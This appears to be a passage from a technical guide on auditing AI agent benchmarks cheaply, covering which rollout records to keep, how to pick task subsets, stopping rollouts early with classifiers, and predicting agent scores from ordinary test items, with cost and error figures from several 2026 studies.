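| Field | Why another auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version and a hash of each task's files | To see whether the task has changed |
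| Instruction and starting files | To see what the agent could have known |
| Model version, provider, settings and date | To tell whether two rollouts used the same model |
| Scaffold version, prompts and limits | To separate scaffold faults from the agent's mistakes |
| Identifiers for the run, task and repeat | To match rollouts and count repeats correctly |
| Model outputs, tool calls, tool results and screenshots | To trace how the agent reached its result |
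| Final state | To grade the work again |
| Grader version, input and full output | To check the verdict |
| Reason the rollout ended | To separate wrong answers from timeouts and crashes |
| Tokens, running time and cost | To budget for new rollouts |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file.

Auditors can easily overlook why a rollout ended. When Buchanan and colleagues analysed why agents failed, they had to exclude about 27% of the original rollouts because of infrastructure errors such as crashed containers. They kept rollouts that ran out of time, and 11.8% of those had passed. An auditor who saw only successes and failures couldn't have separated the infrastructure errors from the timeouts.

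Even a large collection of saved records can be unusable if identifiers are missing. Zhao and colleagues left a set of 12,326 traces out of one test, partly because its documentation didn't show which traces came from the same original rollout. Treating all the traces as independent would have overstated the amount of evidence.

The Every Eval Ever project's software checks whether records follow its common format, but neither it nor the project's converters can restore anything the original tool didn't save. Evaluators have to decide before the run to keep the final state and the grader's output, because many systems delete the container as soon as the rollout ends.

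## Running only some of the tasks

A new agent has no saved records, so an auditor has to run it on at least part of the benchmark to check its score. If running a fifth of the tasks gave the same result as running all of them, a $760 run would cost about $150. How closely the results on a subset match those on the full benchmark depends on which tasks the auditor picks and whether the aim is to estimate a score, rank agents or find faults.

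Researchers first shortened question-and-answer benchmarks, where many questions separate strong models from weak ones in much the same way. In 2024, for example, the tinyBenchmarks method estimated scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of roughly 14,000 questions, from only 100 of them (She and Lin, *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, 2026).

### Why agent benchmarks are harder to shrink

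Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks. If an agent solves a share *p* of *N* tasks and an auditor runs a random *k* of them, the standard error of the measured share is

standard error = √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*k* × (*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1) ]

For a system that solves 60% of questions, running 100 out of 14,000 (0.7%) gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The same precision requires running 84 tasks (17%) on a 500-task benchmark and 34 tasks (68%) on a 50-task one.

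Choosing tasks carefully can work better than drawing them at random, but it usually requires results from earlier agents, and each result requires a rollout. The seven HAL benchmarks that Ndzomga studied had usable results for only 13 to 38 agents each. Scaffolds also keep changing, which makes past difficulty a weaker guide to the next agent. For example, an agent with a better search tool may solve web tasks that every earlier agent failed.

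Song and colleagues avoid agent tasks altogether and predict scores from cheaper non-agent tests, but that leaves an auditor with no trajectories to read.

### Keeping tasks of medium difficulty

Ndzomga proposes a simple rule: run a new agent only on tasks with a past solve rate of 30% to 70%. The reasoning comes from item response theory, which test designers use to decide which exam questions best measure a student's ability. It gives each agent an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *b*, and assumes that the agent solves the task with probability

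*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *θ*))

A rollout ends in success (*x* = 1) or failure (*x* = 0). The log-likelihood of that result is *x* ln *p* + (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *p*), and its slope with respect to *θ* works out as *x* − *p*. The steeper the slope tends to be, the more precisely the result pins down the agent's ability. The average of the squared slope, called the Fisher information, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

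A task's information is largest, at 0.25, when the agent has an even chance of solving it, and zero when success or failure is certain. Information from separate tasks adds up, so one task that the agent solves half the time gives about as much information as five that it solves 5% of the time. The information is still 0.21 at solve rates of 30% and 70%, and it falls to half its maximum only at about 15% and 85%, so the theory alone would allow a wider band than 30% to 70%. Ndzomga chose the narrower band before looking at the results, to cut roughly half the tasks.

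The formula uses the new agent's chance of success, which nobody knows yet, so the rule uses earlier agents' average success rate instead. This works if the new agent is about as good as they were. If it solves 90% of the tasks that they solved half the time, each of those tasks has an information of only 0.09.

Ndzomga tested the rule on eight benchmarks. The richest data came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 101 agents in 23 scaffolds and five attempts at each task. The other seven benchmarks came from HAL, with two scaffolds each and mostly one attempt per task. In each test, Ndzomga set some agents aside, chose tasks using the results of the others, and checked how well those tasks reproduced the full ranking. Depending on the test, the agents set aside were a single agent, a random fifth, all those with one scaffold, or the newest ones.

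The table compares the rule with two alternatives that ran the same number of tasks. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the task that most improves predictions of the known agents' scores. Random selection used 100 draws in each test. The figures are rank correlations with the full benchmark, averaged over the tests except in the last column.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | 30–70% rule | Greedy | Random | Worst random draw |
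|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
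| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

Greedy selection did best on Terminal-Bench, where it could learn from 101 agents, and badly on Online Mind2Web, where it had only 22 and overfitted to them. On the first four benchmarks, the average random draw was nearly as good as the rule, but an auditor makes only one draw, and it may be a bad one. The last column overstates this risk because it shows the worst of several hundred draws. The rule's worst correlation on the first seven benchmarks was 0.87, but that is the worst of far fewer results.

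Most of the benefit comes from leaving out tasks that nearly every agent fails. Running only the easiest tasks gave an average correlation of 0.89 over all the tests, almost as high as the rule's 0.91, while running only the hardest gave 0.64. On four of the benchmarks, the rule selected mostly the easiest tasks.

On every benchmark except SciCode, the rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. It would reduce the median cost of running one agent on the six HAL benchmarks involved from about $723 to $276. That estimate is calculated as if every task on a benchmark cost the same. Failed rollouts tend to cost more, so dropping hard tasks probably saves more per task than average, and dropping easy ones less.

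SciCode is the exception because only four of its 65 tasks had past solve rates in the band. Ndzomga left SciCode out of the main results and recommends a wider band, up to 15–85%, whenever fewer than 10% of the tasks fall in the usual band.

The rule also first needs full runs of five to ten agents to give usable solve rates, and about 15 to give stable ones. A leaderboard can spread the cost of those runs over every later agent. Someone auditing a single agent can't, and depends on the benchmark publishing results for each task, which most benchmarks don't do.

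### Why rankings survive a new scaffold better than scores

Ndzomga also tried to predict each agent's full score from the selected tasks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when the test left out one agent at a time. When the test left out all agents using one scaffold, they explained 65%, while the rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. On Online Mind2Web, the predictions for an unfamiliar scaffold were less accurate than giving every agent the average score, yet the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

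The explanation is that a new scaffold may stretch or shift all the scores in a similar way:

full score ≈ *α* × subset score + *β*

Suppose three agents score 40%, 50% and 60% on the subset, and with familiar scaffolds the full score has always been 10 points higher. An auditor would predict 50%, 60% and 70%. If the new scaffold changes the slope *α* to 0.5 and the intercept *β* to 20, the true scores are 40%, 45% and 50%. The predictions are wrong by 10 to 20 points, but the order is right. It stays right as long as *α* is positive and the remaining errors are smaller than the gaps between agents.

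A scaffold tuned to one company's model can break this pattern by helping only that model. Ndzomga suggests that such gains are rarely large enough to lift a weak model past a much stronger one, or that such scaffolds are too few to matter, but the data can't show which explanation is right.

High correlations are also easier to get on a leaderboard that mixes very weak and very strong agents, because most pairs are easy to order. In the test that left out a scaffold, about 10% of pairs were still ordered wrongly. An audit of six agents compares 15 pairs, so at that rate one or two would be wrong, most likely among the closely ranked agents whose order is in dispute.

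### Choosing tasks without earlier results

A new benchmark has no past solve rates to guide the choice of tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared random sampling with 13 ways of choosing tasks from their descriptions and other information about them, on ten benchmarks with results for 12 to 101 agents.

The best method for estimating scores was category partition, adapted from software testing. It sorts tasks into categories by features such as their code repository, the length of their description and whether the description contains an error trace. It then takes the longest remaining task from each category in turn. When 20% of the tasks were run, this method had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks.

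For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, the method reduced the cost from $225 to $47 by running 100 tasks instead of 500, and its estimate was only 0.8 points off. This single case is weak evidence, because if the agent solves about 73% of tasks, as the random samples suggest, about one in six random samples of 100 tasks would come at least as close. The results across ten benchmarks are more convincing.

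To find failures, Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of each task and ran the hardest first, which worked better than category partition. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent failed 53% of the tasks chosen this way, compared with 27% of those chosen at random. An auditor who wants failed trajectories to read would get about twice as many for the same number of rollouts. But the agent's score on those tasks would be 47%, far below its score on the whole benchmark, so the auditor needs a different subset to estimate that score.

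### How many tasks settle a comparison

An auditor often needs to know only whether agent A really beats agent B. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) replays finished evaluations, revealing the recorded results a few at a time in many different orders, and checks when they support the same conclusion as the full benchmark.

**Paired differences.** Agents A and B run the same tasks. Each task scores +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. A's lead is the average score. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which both agents solve 250, neither solves 150, only A solves 60 and only B solves 40. A leads by 62% to 58%, entirely because of the 100 tasks on which they differ. If the auditor runs both agents on the same random 100 tasks, the standard error of the lead is 4.0 points. If each agent ran its own random 100, it would be 6.2 points.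 Even the paired comparison is too imprecise to confirm a four-point lead.

**The coverage rule.** A partial run could by chance include mostly tasks from a repository where A is strong. Huang therefore requires each group of tasks to appear roughly in proportion to its size. If a budget allows *k* of the benchmark's *N* tasks, a group of *n* tasks must supply at least *kn*/*N* of them, rounded down, with a minimum of one. With a budget of 100 tasks out of 500, a repository with 230 tasks must supply at least 46, and one with three tasks must supply at least one. The groups are repositories for SWE-bench, service domains for TAU-bench, and combinations of difficulty and data split for AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps by writing code.

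The replay draws 200 samples (500 for TAU-bench) with replacement from the tasks already revealed and recalculates the lead in each. If more than 5% of the samples reverse the lead, or the tasks don't meet the coverage rule, the comparison stays unresolved.

A budget is sufficient if it meets four targets. The partial run may favour A in at most 5% of the cases where the full benchmark result is against A, and may reject A in at most 5% of the cases where the full result is for A. At most 5% of cases may end in a conclusion that breaks the coverage rule. At most 25% of comparisons may stay unresolved, because without this limit a method could look accurate by deciding only the easy comparisons.

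Huang tested budgets in steps of five percentage points. The last three columns show the smallest sufficient share of tasks, depending on how large a lead A needs.

| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks per comparison | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 18 | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| TAU-bench | 4 | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
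| SWE-bench Lite | 24 | 300 | None up to 95% | 55% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs, running a quarter of the tasks was enough to meet the error and coverage targets, but it left 56% of comparisons unresolved. Running 95% of the tasks still left 27% unresolved. Nearly half the pairs of agents were within 10 points of each other, and when any lead counts, a single task can decide a comparison.

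Reproducing such tiny leads may also be pointless. The replay treats each recorded verdict as fixed, but scores from repeated full runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by several points. If A leads by one task, B might well lead in a new full run.

The 90% for SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. About 69% of the pairs there were more than 10 points apart, close to the 71% on AppWorld, so close contests can't explain the difference between 90% and 15%. Much of it probably comes from the coverage rule. Huang links the late improvement on Verified to better coverage of the repositories. On SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough for any lead when each repository was allowed to fall one task short. An auditor who merged small repositories into larger groups before starting might therefore need much less than 90% of the tasks, though Huang didn't test this.

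### Why running the cheapest tasks first failed

Running the cheapest tasks first saves money, but it can miss large differences between agents. Huang tested this approach on TAU-bench, where the records include costs, and forced a conclusion after a quarter of the tasks. Those tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost of running the agent on every task, but they broke the coverage rule every time because they didn't represent the airline, retail and telecom domains in the right proportions. The partial run missed four of the five leads of more than five points and both leads of more than ten. Four agents are too few for the exact error rate to mean much, but choosing tasks by cost can produce an unrepresentative mix on other benchmarks too.

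Cheap tasks may also be poor at separating agents, because they are often short tasks that both agents solve, which add nothing to either agent's lead. Picking them would also be hard in practice, because the replay sorted tasks by the tested agent's own costs, which an auditor would learn only by running the agent.

### Retesting an agent that keeps changing

Developers may test successive versions of one agent many times a week, which gives them plenty of past results. She and Lin studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its benchmark has 519 questions, and each run takes about three hours. They had results from 574 runs over 52 days, used the first 287 to design shorter tests, and tried those tests on the other 287.

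They compared several approaches:

- Random sampling draws the questions afresh for each run.
- A fixed subset ranks all the questions by difficulty, divides the ranking into equal bands and takes the middle question from each.
- Adaptive testing re-estimates the agent's ability after every answer and then picks the question with the most information. One version assumes a single ability and the other allows several.
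- Caching skips questions that nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the past week and reuses the usual verdict.

The table gives the average error in the estimated score, in percentage points. Caching can't run an exact number of questions, so its figures are for the nearest share of the benchmark.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
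| Fixed subset | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| Caching | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 |

Caching did worst because it rounds pass rates. At its loosest setting, it counted a question that had passed 70% of the time as a certain pass. It also can't detect a new failure on a question it skips, and developers most need to know about failures on questions that used to pass.

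Adaptive testing that measured several abilities was the most accurate method, but the team deployed the fixed subset. In adaptive testing, each question depends on the previous result, so the questions must run one at a time. If each rollout took 20 minutes, as in the shop task, 200 questions would take almost three days, compared with 80 minutes for a fixed subset of the same size on 50 workers. A fixed subset also lets developers compare two versions question by question.

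The fixed subset also worked well on other agents. She and Lin applied it without adjustment to 299 runs from five other agent families, and 200 questions gave an average error of 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling. A subset based on one day of earlier runs was about as accurate as one based on four weeks. However, all the results come from one organisation and one benchmark, and She and Lin didn't measure how often a shorter test would miss a real decline. An average error of 1.4 points could easily hide a one-point drop. Running the same questions each time should cancel some of that error when a developer compares two versions.

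### Choosing tasks from trajectories

An agent may fail two tasks for different reasons, and pass-or-fail results can't distinguish them. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used trajectories to choose tasks for retesting programming agents.

To choose which tasks to run, evaluators can first group them by how many earlier full runs solved them. They then remove words that give away the outcome, such as "passed", from each trajectory and convert it into a list of numbers, so that similar trajectories have similar numbers. From each group, they take the tasks whose trajectories are closest to the group's average.

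The data covered 58 runs and 31,779 trajectories. In 45 runs nothing changed, in six the model or settings changed, and in seven the scaffold often changed as well. For the last two sets, the study built 1,000 artificial benchmarks of 250 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified. It chose tasks using earlier runs and tested them on later ones. The table shows errors in percentage points for 10% subsets, which here means about 25 tasks. The largest error is the worst over all the later runs, and for random methods it is the value for a typical draw.

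| Choice of tasks | Model changed: typical error | Largest error | Scaffold changed: typical error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.3 | 13.8 | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| Random within groups | 5.0 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 9.6 |
| Most typical trajectories | 4.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 9.0 |

Grouping by past results, which needs no trajectories, produced most of the improvement. Adding trajectories helped a little more, mainly in small subsets. When the scaffold changed and the subset held 20% or 30% of the tasks, they no longer reduced the typical error.

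They are more useful as protection against bad luck. In one case, a random draw within the groups picked 12 tasks that one agent happened to solve, giving it a score of 100% when its true score was 43%. Choosing the most typical trajectories instead gave 42%.

Running 10% of the tasks used 10.5% of the tokens, so the saving was roughly proportional. The cost of individual tasks varied by a factor of up to 492, so a single random 10% draw could cost from about 6% to 15% of a full run. An auditor with a fixed budget should allow for this range.

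Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcomes*, predict an agent's score on a full benchmark from as few as 20 tasks. They estimate that running Claude Opus 4.8 on all 480 tasks of APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work, costs about $10,900. At the average cost per task, 20 tasks would cost about $450. Their method learns from earlier agents' results and from six features of their trajectories, including the number of steps, the share of failed tool calls and how often the agent checked its work. On APEX-Agents and a benchmark of tool calls, its average error was 14.5% to 28.2% lower than that of the best competing methods.

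With so few tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the new agent resembling earlier ones. Running only 20 tasks also makes faults easier to miss. If 5% of the tasks have a fault unrelated to how the method chooses tasks, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the 20 has it.

### Which faults a subset leaves out

All these methods treat the recorded verdicts as correct and try to reproduce the full benchmark's result, including its mistakes. If a leaked answer raises one agent's score by ten points, a good subset will show the same ten-point increase. An auditor therefore has to consider which faults each choice of tasks would hide.

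| Tasks run | Most useful for | Failures it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past solve rate of 30–70% | Ranking several agents | Broken tasks that nobody solves, and leaks or lenient graders that let almost everyone pass |
| Random, with a coverage rule | Deciding whether one agent beats another | Faults that affect both agents equally, and rare faults within a group |
| Fixed subset across all difficulties | Tracking one agent's score | Any fault in a question outside the subset, however often the test runs |
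| Most typical trajectories | Quick checks between full runs | Unusual failures, especially those that a new scaffold introduces |
| Hardest first, as a model judges them | Collecting failures to read | False successes on easy tasks |
| Cheapest first | Checking that the agent and grader run at all | Faults in long tasks and in whole task groups |

Ayyad and colleagues recognise the problem with typical trajectories. For larger changes to an agent, they suggest a version that reserves a tenth of the subset for the most unusual trajectories.

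Ranking and auditing conflict most sharply under the 30–70% rule. The rule excludes tasks that no agent has solved because they add nothing to a ranking, but a solve rate of zero is also one of the best reasons to suspect that a task is broken. Three of the four Terminal-Bench repairs described earlier were to tasks with solve rates of 5% or less, which the rule would have excluded. If a repair makes a task moderately difficult, the task still stays out of the subset until someone recalculates its solve rate.

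Excluding tasks is less of a problem for faults that static inspection can find, because a model can inspect 300 excluded tasks for about $180. But static inspection misses many faults, so some of the excluded tasks also need rollouts.

One solution is to add a separate random sample of the excluded tasks. This is an inference from the evidence above, and none of these studies tested it. The auditor should sample the hard and easy tasks separately, because broken tasks and overly strict graders are more likely among the hard ones, while leaks and lenient graders are more likely among the easy ones.

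Suppose a 500-task benchmark has 200 tasks in the band, 100 below it and 200 above it. The auditor runs the new agent on all 200 tasks in the band and on 30 random tasks from each excluded group, then reads the 60 trajectories from the excluded groups and inspects their tasks. At $1.52 a rollout, those 60 extra rollouts cost about $91, and the whole run costs $395 instead of $760. For agents with saved records, the auditor can sample existing trajectories from the excluded tasks and pay only for the reading.

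If none of the 30 hard tasks is faulty, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most eight of the 100 in the whole group are, provided the checks would have caught any fault. If six of the 30 are faulty, the best estimate for the whole group is 20, and the auditor should inspect the other 70 before relying on the benchmark's scores.

The extra sample also makes it possible to estimate the full score. Suppose the agent solves 55% of the tasks in the band, 10% of the hard sample and 90% of the easy sample. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives

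0.4 × 55% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.4 × 90% = 60%

Using the band alone would have underestimated the score by five points. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, no better than the 2.1 points from a simple random sample of 260 tasks. An auditor who needs only the score might as well draw all 260 at random. The split design is worth the extra work when the auditor also wants to rank several agents and check the tasks on which nearly all of them fail or succeed.

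## Stopping runs early or predicting scores from cheaper tests

After choosing which tasks to run, an auditor can save more money by ending rollouts before the agent finishes. The auditor can also skip agent tasks entirely and predict the agent's score from ordinary test questions. Both methods replace real verdicts with predictions and leave the auditor with less evidence to examine.

### How EarlyEval decides when to stop

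Shi and colleagues built EarlyEval, a program that watches a rollout and stops it when the outcome looks clear. In their example, an agent spent 45 steps on a bug that made a function return file paths with backslashes instead of forward slashes. The agent had reproduced the bug by step 20, and it fixed it at step 23 by changing one line. It spent the last 22 steps on more tests and never changed the source code again. An observer with the reference solution could have recorded a success at step 23, saving about half the steps and an even larger share of the input tokens.

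EarlyEval learns to make this judgement from other agents' finished rollouts on the same benchmark:

1. Collect old trajectories with their verdicts, leaving out any shorter than 10 steps.
2. Cut each trajectory after every step and label each of these prefixes with the final verdict. The 45-step repair gives 46 prefixes, including an empty one, and all of them count as successes, even those from before the fix. Prefixes from long rollouts get less weight, so every rollout counts equally.
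3. Describe each prefix with about 500 numbers. Some measure behaviour, such as repeated commands or the time since the last error. Others represent the text of the task, the commands and their results. If the benchmark has reference solutions, the rest measure how closely the agent's work overlaps with them.
4. Train two classifiers made of decision trees, one to predict success and the other to predict failure.
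5. Calibrate both on tasks held back from training, so that an output of 0.95 should mean a 95% chance of being right.
6. Run both classifiers after every step of a new rollout. If either reaches its threshold, stop and record the predicted verdict. Otherwise the agent finishes and the grader marks its work as usual.

Decision trees take less than a millisecond per step. A language model in the same role would need a request at every step, which would use up some of the savings.

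### Results on unfamiliar agents

The test used more than 21,000 trajectories, and the predictions for each agent came from classifiers trained only on other agents. On Terminal-Bench, those other agents could still share the tested agent's model or scaffold, so Shi and colleagues ran that test twice, first removing every trajectory with the same model from the training data and then every trajectory with the same scaffold. The third benchmark, Toolathlon, has 108 tasks that require various software tools.

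| Benchmark | Classifiers used | Rollouts stopped | Steps saved | Correct predictions | Average change in solve rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 16 agents | Both | 34.8% | 26.0% | 95.0% | 1.1 points | 0.991 |
| Terminal-Bench, 37 agents, new model | Failure only | 19.3% | 24.6% | 89.4% | 2.0 points | 0.959 |
| Terminal-Bench, 37 agents, new scaffold | Failure only | 11.2% | 12.7% | 91.8% | 0.9 points | 0.994 |
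| Toolathlon, 22 agents | Failure only | 27.6% | 23.0% | 96.6% | 0.9 points | 0.994 |

The share of correct predictions covers only the stopped rollouts, and it depends on switching off the success classifier outside SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench with a new scaffold, only 69% of the predicted successes were right, although the threshold was 0.85. Using both classifiers there would save 17.7% of steps, but only about 84% of the predictions would be correct. A scaffold sets the pacing of a rollout, so calibration on familiar scaffolds can fail on a new one. This problem couldn't show up in the SWE-bench test because all 16 agents used the same scaffold.

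The failure classifier can only lower a score, because it sometimes stops runs that would have succeeded and counts them as failures. With a new model on Terminal-Bench, about a tenth of the stopped rollouts would have succeeded, which explains the two-point loss. The loss also varied by scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 points in OpenHands and 1.2 in Claude Code, so a comparison of those two agents would be off by 3.4 points.

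*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that stops only the runs it predicts will fail and lets the user set what share of eventual successes must be allowed to finish. If that share is 90%, an agent that solves 60% of tasks would lose about six percentage points from its score at most. But the method uses the model's internal activations, which outside auditors can rarely see in a commercial model.

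When both classifiers are on, mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The next table shows the trade-off on SWE-bench Verified. The number of wrong verdicts is calculated from how often each classifier stopped a rollout and how often it was right.

| Threshold | Steps saved | Average change in solve rate | Wrong verdicts per 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 63.4% | 4.1 points | 47 |
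| 0.90 | 42.7% | 2.3 points | 20 |
| 0.95 | 26.0% | 1.1 points | 9 |
| 0.97 | 16.6% | 0.6 points | 4 |

At 0.95, a 500-task run would contain about six false successes and two or three false failures. Someone who needs only the score may accept that, but an auditor studying individual verdicts would have to find about nine new errors. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for repeated tests during development, and full runs for any score that others will cite.

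Removing the behavioural measurements reduced the share of steps saved from 26.0% to 16.4%, while removing the reference solutions reduced it only to 24.7%. The method therefore depends little on knowing the answer.

But the classifiers had seen other agents attempt the same tasks, and may partly have learned which tasks are hard. Removing the task descriptions made almost no difference, but an agent's commands and their results can also identify a task. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested a different predictor on tasks absent from its training data. For comparison, it still needs a few finished rollouts of each new task, some successful and some failed. On τ²-bench, its predictions were right for 84% of stopped rollouts, and it saved 20% of steps. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, they were right for 90%, and it saved 16%. On AgentClinic, which simulates medical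 consultations, it did little better than chance. The test left out tasks that a model always solved or always failed, which are the easiest to predict.

### What a stopped rollout leaves out

EarlyEval's accuracy measures how often its predictions match the grader's result, even when the grader is wrong. If earlier agents failed the shop task because the grading script rejected correct totals in dollars, the failure classifier may learn that agents that write dollars fail, and stop the next one before it finishes. An auditor who later repairs the script would then have no final totals file to regrade.

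Stopping at a predicted success can hide a later failure. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of software repairs by five models, then ran the benchmark's tests on each version. In 1% to 8% of the rollouts that reached a correct version, the model later broke it and the rollout ended in failure. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) describes an agent whose change exactly matched the reference solution at turn 34. Fourteen steps later, the agent tried to repeat the change and accidentally deleted a neighbouring line that the program needed. Stopping the run at turn 34 would have credited the agent with a repair it didn't deliver.

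Stopping a run early also removes the steps that show how the agent checks its work. Cim and colleagues found that testing and other verification made up 48% to 63% of the steps after the first correct version. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell a careful agent from one that would have submitted the change untested. The auditor also can't see damage the agent would have done later, such as deleting a database while cleaning up.

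*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports human annotations of 1,184 failed rollouts on Terminal-Bench. The median step was 7 for the decisive error and around 16 for the first visible sign of trouble. Stopping a run at step 10 because a classifier correctly predicts failure may therefore end the record before it shows what went wrong.

Pausing the container instead of deleting it would preserve some of this evidence. The auditor could run the grader on the unfinished work, or resume the rollout if the prediction looked doubtful. Even if the unfinished work passed, the agent might have broken it had the run continued.

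### Predicting agent scores from ordinary questions

PACE, developed by Song and colleagues, predicts a model's score on an agent benchmark without running an agent. It uses the model's results on 100 items from cheaper tests of skills such as planning, following instructions and reading images.

PACE starts with 14 models whose agent scores are already known and their results on 19 ordinary benchmarks. It selects items from those benchmarks in two ways. The first favours items that rank the models in nearly the same order as the agent benchmark does. The second also favours items that capture the main differences among models across the whole pool of items. PACE then fits a regression on each set and takes a weighted average of the two predicted scores.

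Choosing 100 items with so few models risks overfitting. Lasso, a standard method that chooses items and fits their weights together, had an average error of 0.5 points on the models used to fit it and 5.7 on a model left out. PACE chooses the items first and then fits the weights to many resampled versions of the agent scores. Its average error was 2.9 points on the models used to fit it and 3.8 on a model left out. The table gives results for models left out of both steps.

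| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

At Song and colleagues' prices, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595, while the 100 substitute items cost a dollar or two. The lower figure excludes the cost of the agent runs and ordinary tests needed to build the predictor.

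PACE's small error on SWE-bench Verified probably reflects how close the models' scores were, because it still put about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order. Of the 100 items it chose, 63 are visual puzzles or questions about web pages, although the benchmark's repairs involve only text. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate strong models well. With tens of thousands of candidate items and 14 models, some may also match the ranking by chance.

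All the agent scores came from the OpenHands scaffold, and the 100 items contain no information about scaffolds. PACE would therefore predict the same score for a model in any scaffold, even though changing the scaffold can move a score by ten points or more.

Scores are also harder to predict for new models that are stronger than all the earlier ones. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a benchmark score from at most 50 of its questions. When the new models were better than those used to build the predictor, no existing method consistently beat the average score on a random sample of questions. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar result. Both studies predicted scores from questions in the same benchmark, which should be easier than PACE's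 task. Leaving out one of 14 models doesn't test well how a method handles a new strongest model, because the other 13 usually include models stronger than the one left out.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, ran a more realistic test of a related method, which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. For each of 27 models, they used only five of the model's own scores and data from models released earlier. The median error was 4.8 points. They caution that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails and whether it has seen the test data.

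PACE gives an auditor no trajectory, final state or verdict on any agent task, and it reproduces errors in the scores it learned from. It could still help an auditor decide where to look. If a model scores 15 points above its prediction on SWE-bench Verified, the trajectories are worth reading, because the cause might be a leaked answer, a lenient grader or a good scaffold. A developer could defeat this check by training on the 100 items, since they are public.

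### Letting a random share of rollouts finish

An auditor can measure the errors from early stopping by choosing some rollouts at random before they start and letting them finish. The classifiers still run on these rollouts, but they only record when they would have stopped each one and what verdict they would have predicted. The auditor then compares the predicted verdict with the grader's.

Gill and colleagues did something similar while training an agent, forcing 4 of every 16 rollouts to finish. At the same threshold, the agent learned about equally well with and without this reserve. An auditor still needs the reserve to find out how often the predictions are wrong.

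The check adds fairly few steps, because rollouts that neither classifier would stop run to completion anyway. On SWE-bench Verified at a threshold of 0.95, EarlyEval would stop about 174 of 500 rollouts. Letting a random quarter of all rollouts finish would include about 44 of these and would reduce the saving from 26% of steps to about 20%. If all 44 predictions were correct, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 7% of the agent's stopped rollouts had wrong verdicts.

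The auditor needs to check the predictions for each agent separately. Suppose they are right 95% of the time for five agents and 70% of the time for a sixth with an unfamiliar scaffold. If each agent has the same number of stopped rollouts, the combined accuracy is 91%, which looks acceptable but hides the sixth agent's low accuracy. The auditor should also check predicted successes and failures separately, since one classifier can be much less reliable than the other. If an agent's predictions prove unreliable, the auditor needs to run that agent's stopped rollouts to the end. For smaller errors, the auditor can correct the solve rate with the formulas used for automated judges.

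The finished rollouts also show what agents do after the point where they would have been stopped, but they may miss rare incidents. If 2% of the stopped rollouts would have ended with the agent deleting something important, there is about a 41% chance that none of the 44 finished rollouts would show it.

This comparison also finds only cases where the prediction differs from the grader's verdict. If the grader wrongly rejects totals in dollars, the two will match, so the auditor still has to read some finished trajectories and inspect the grader.

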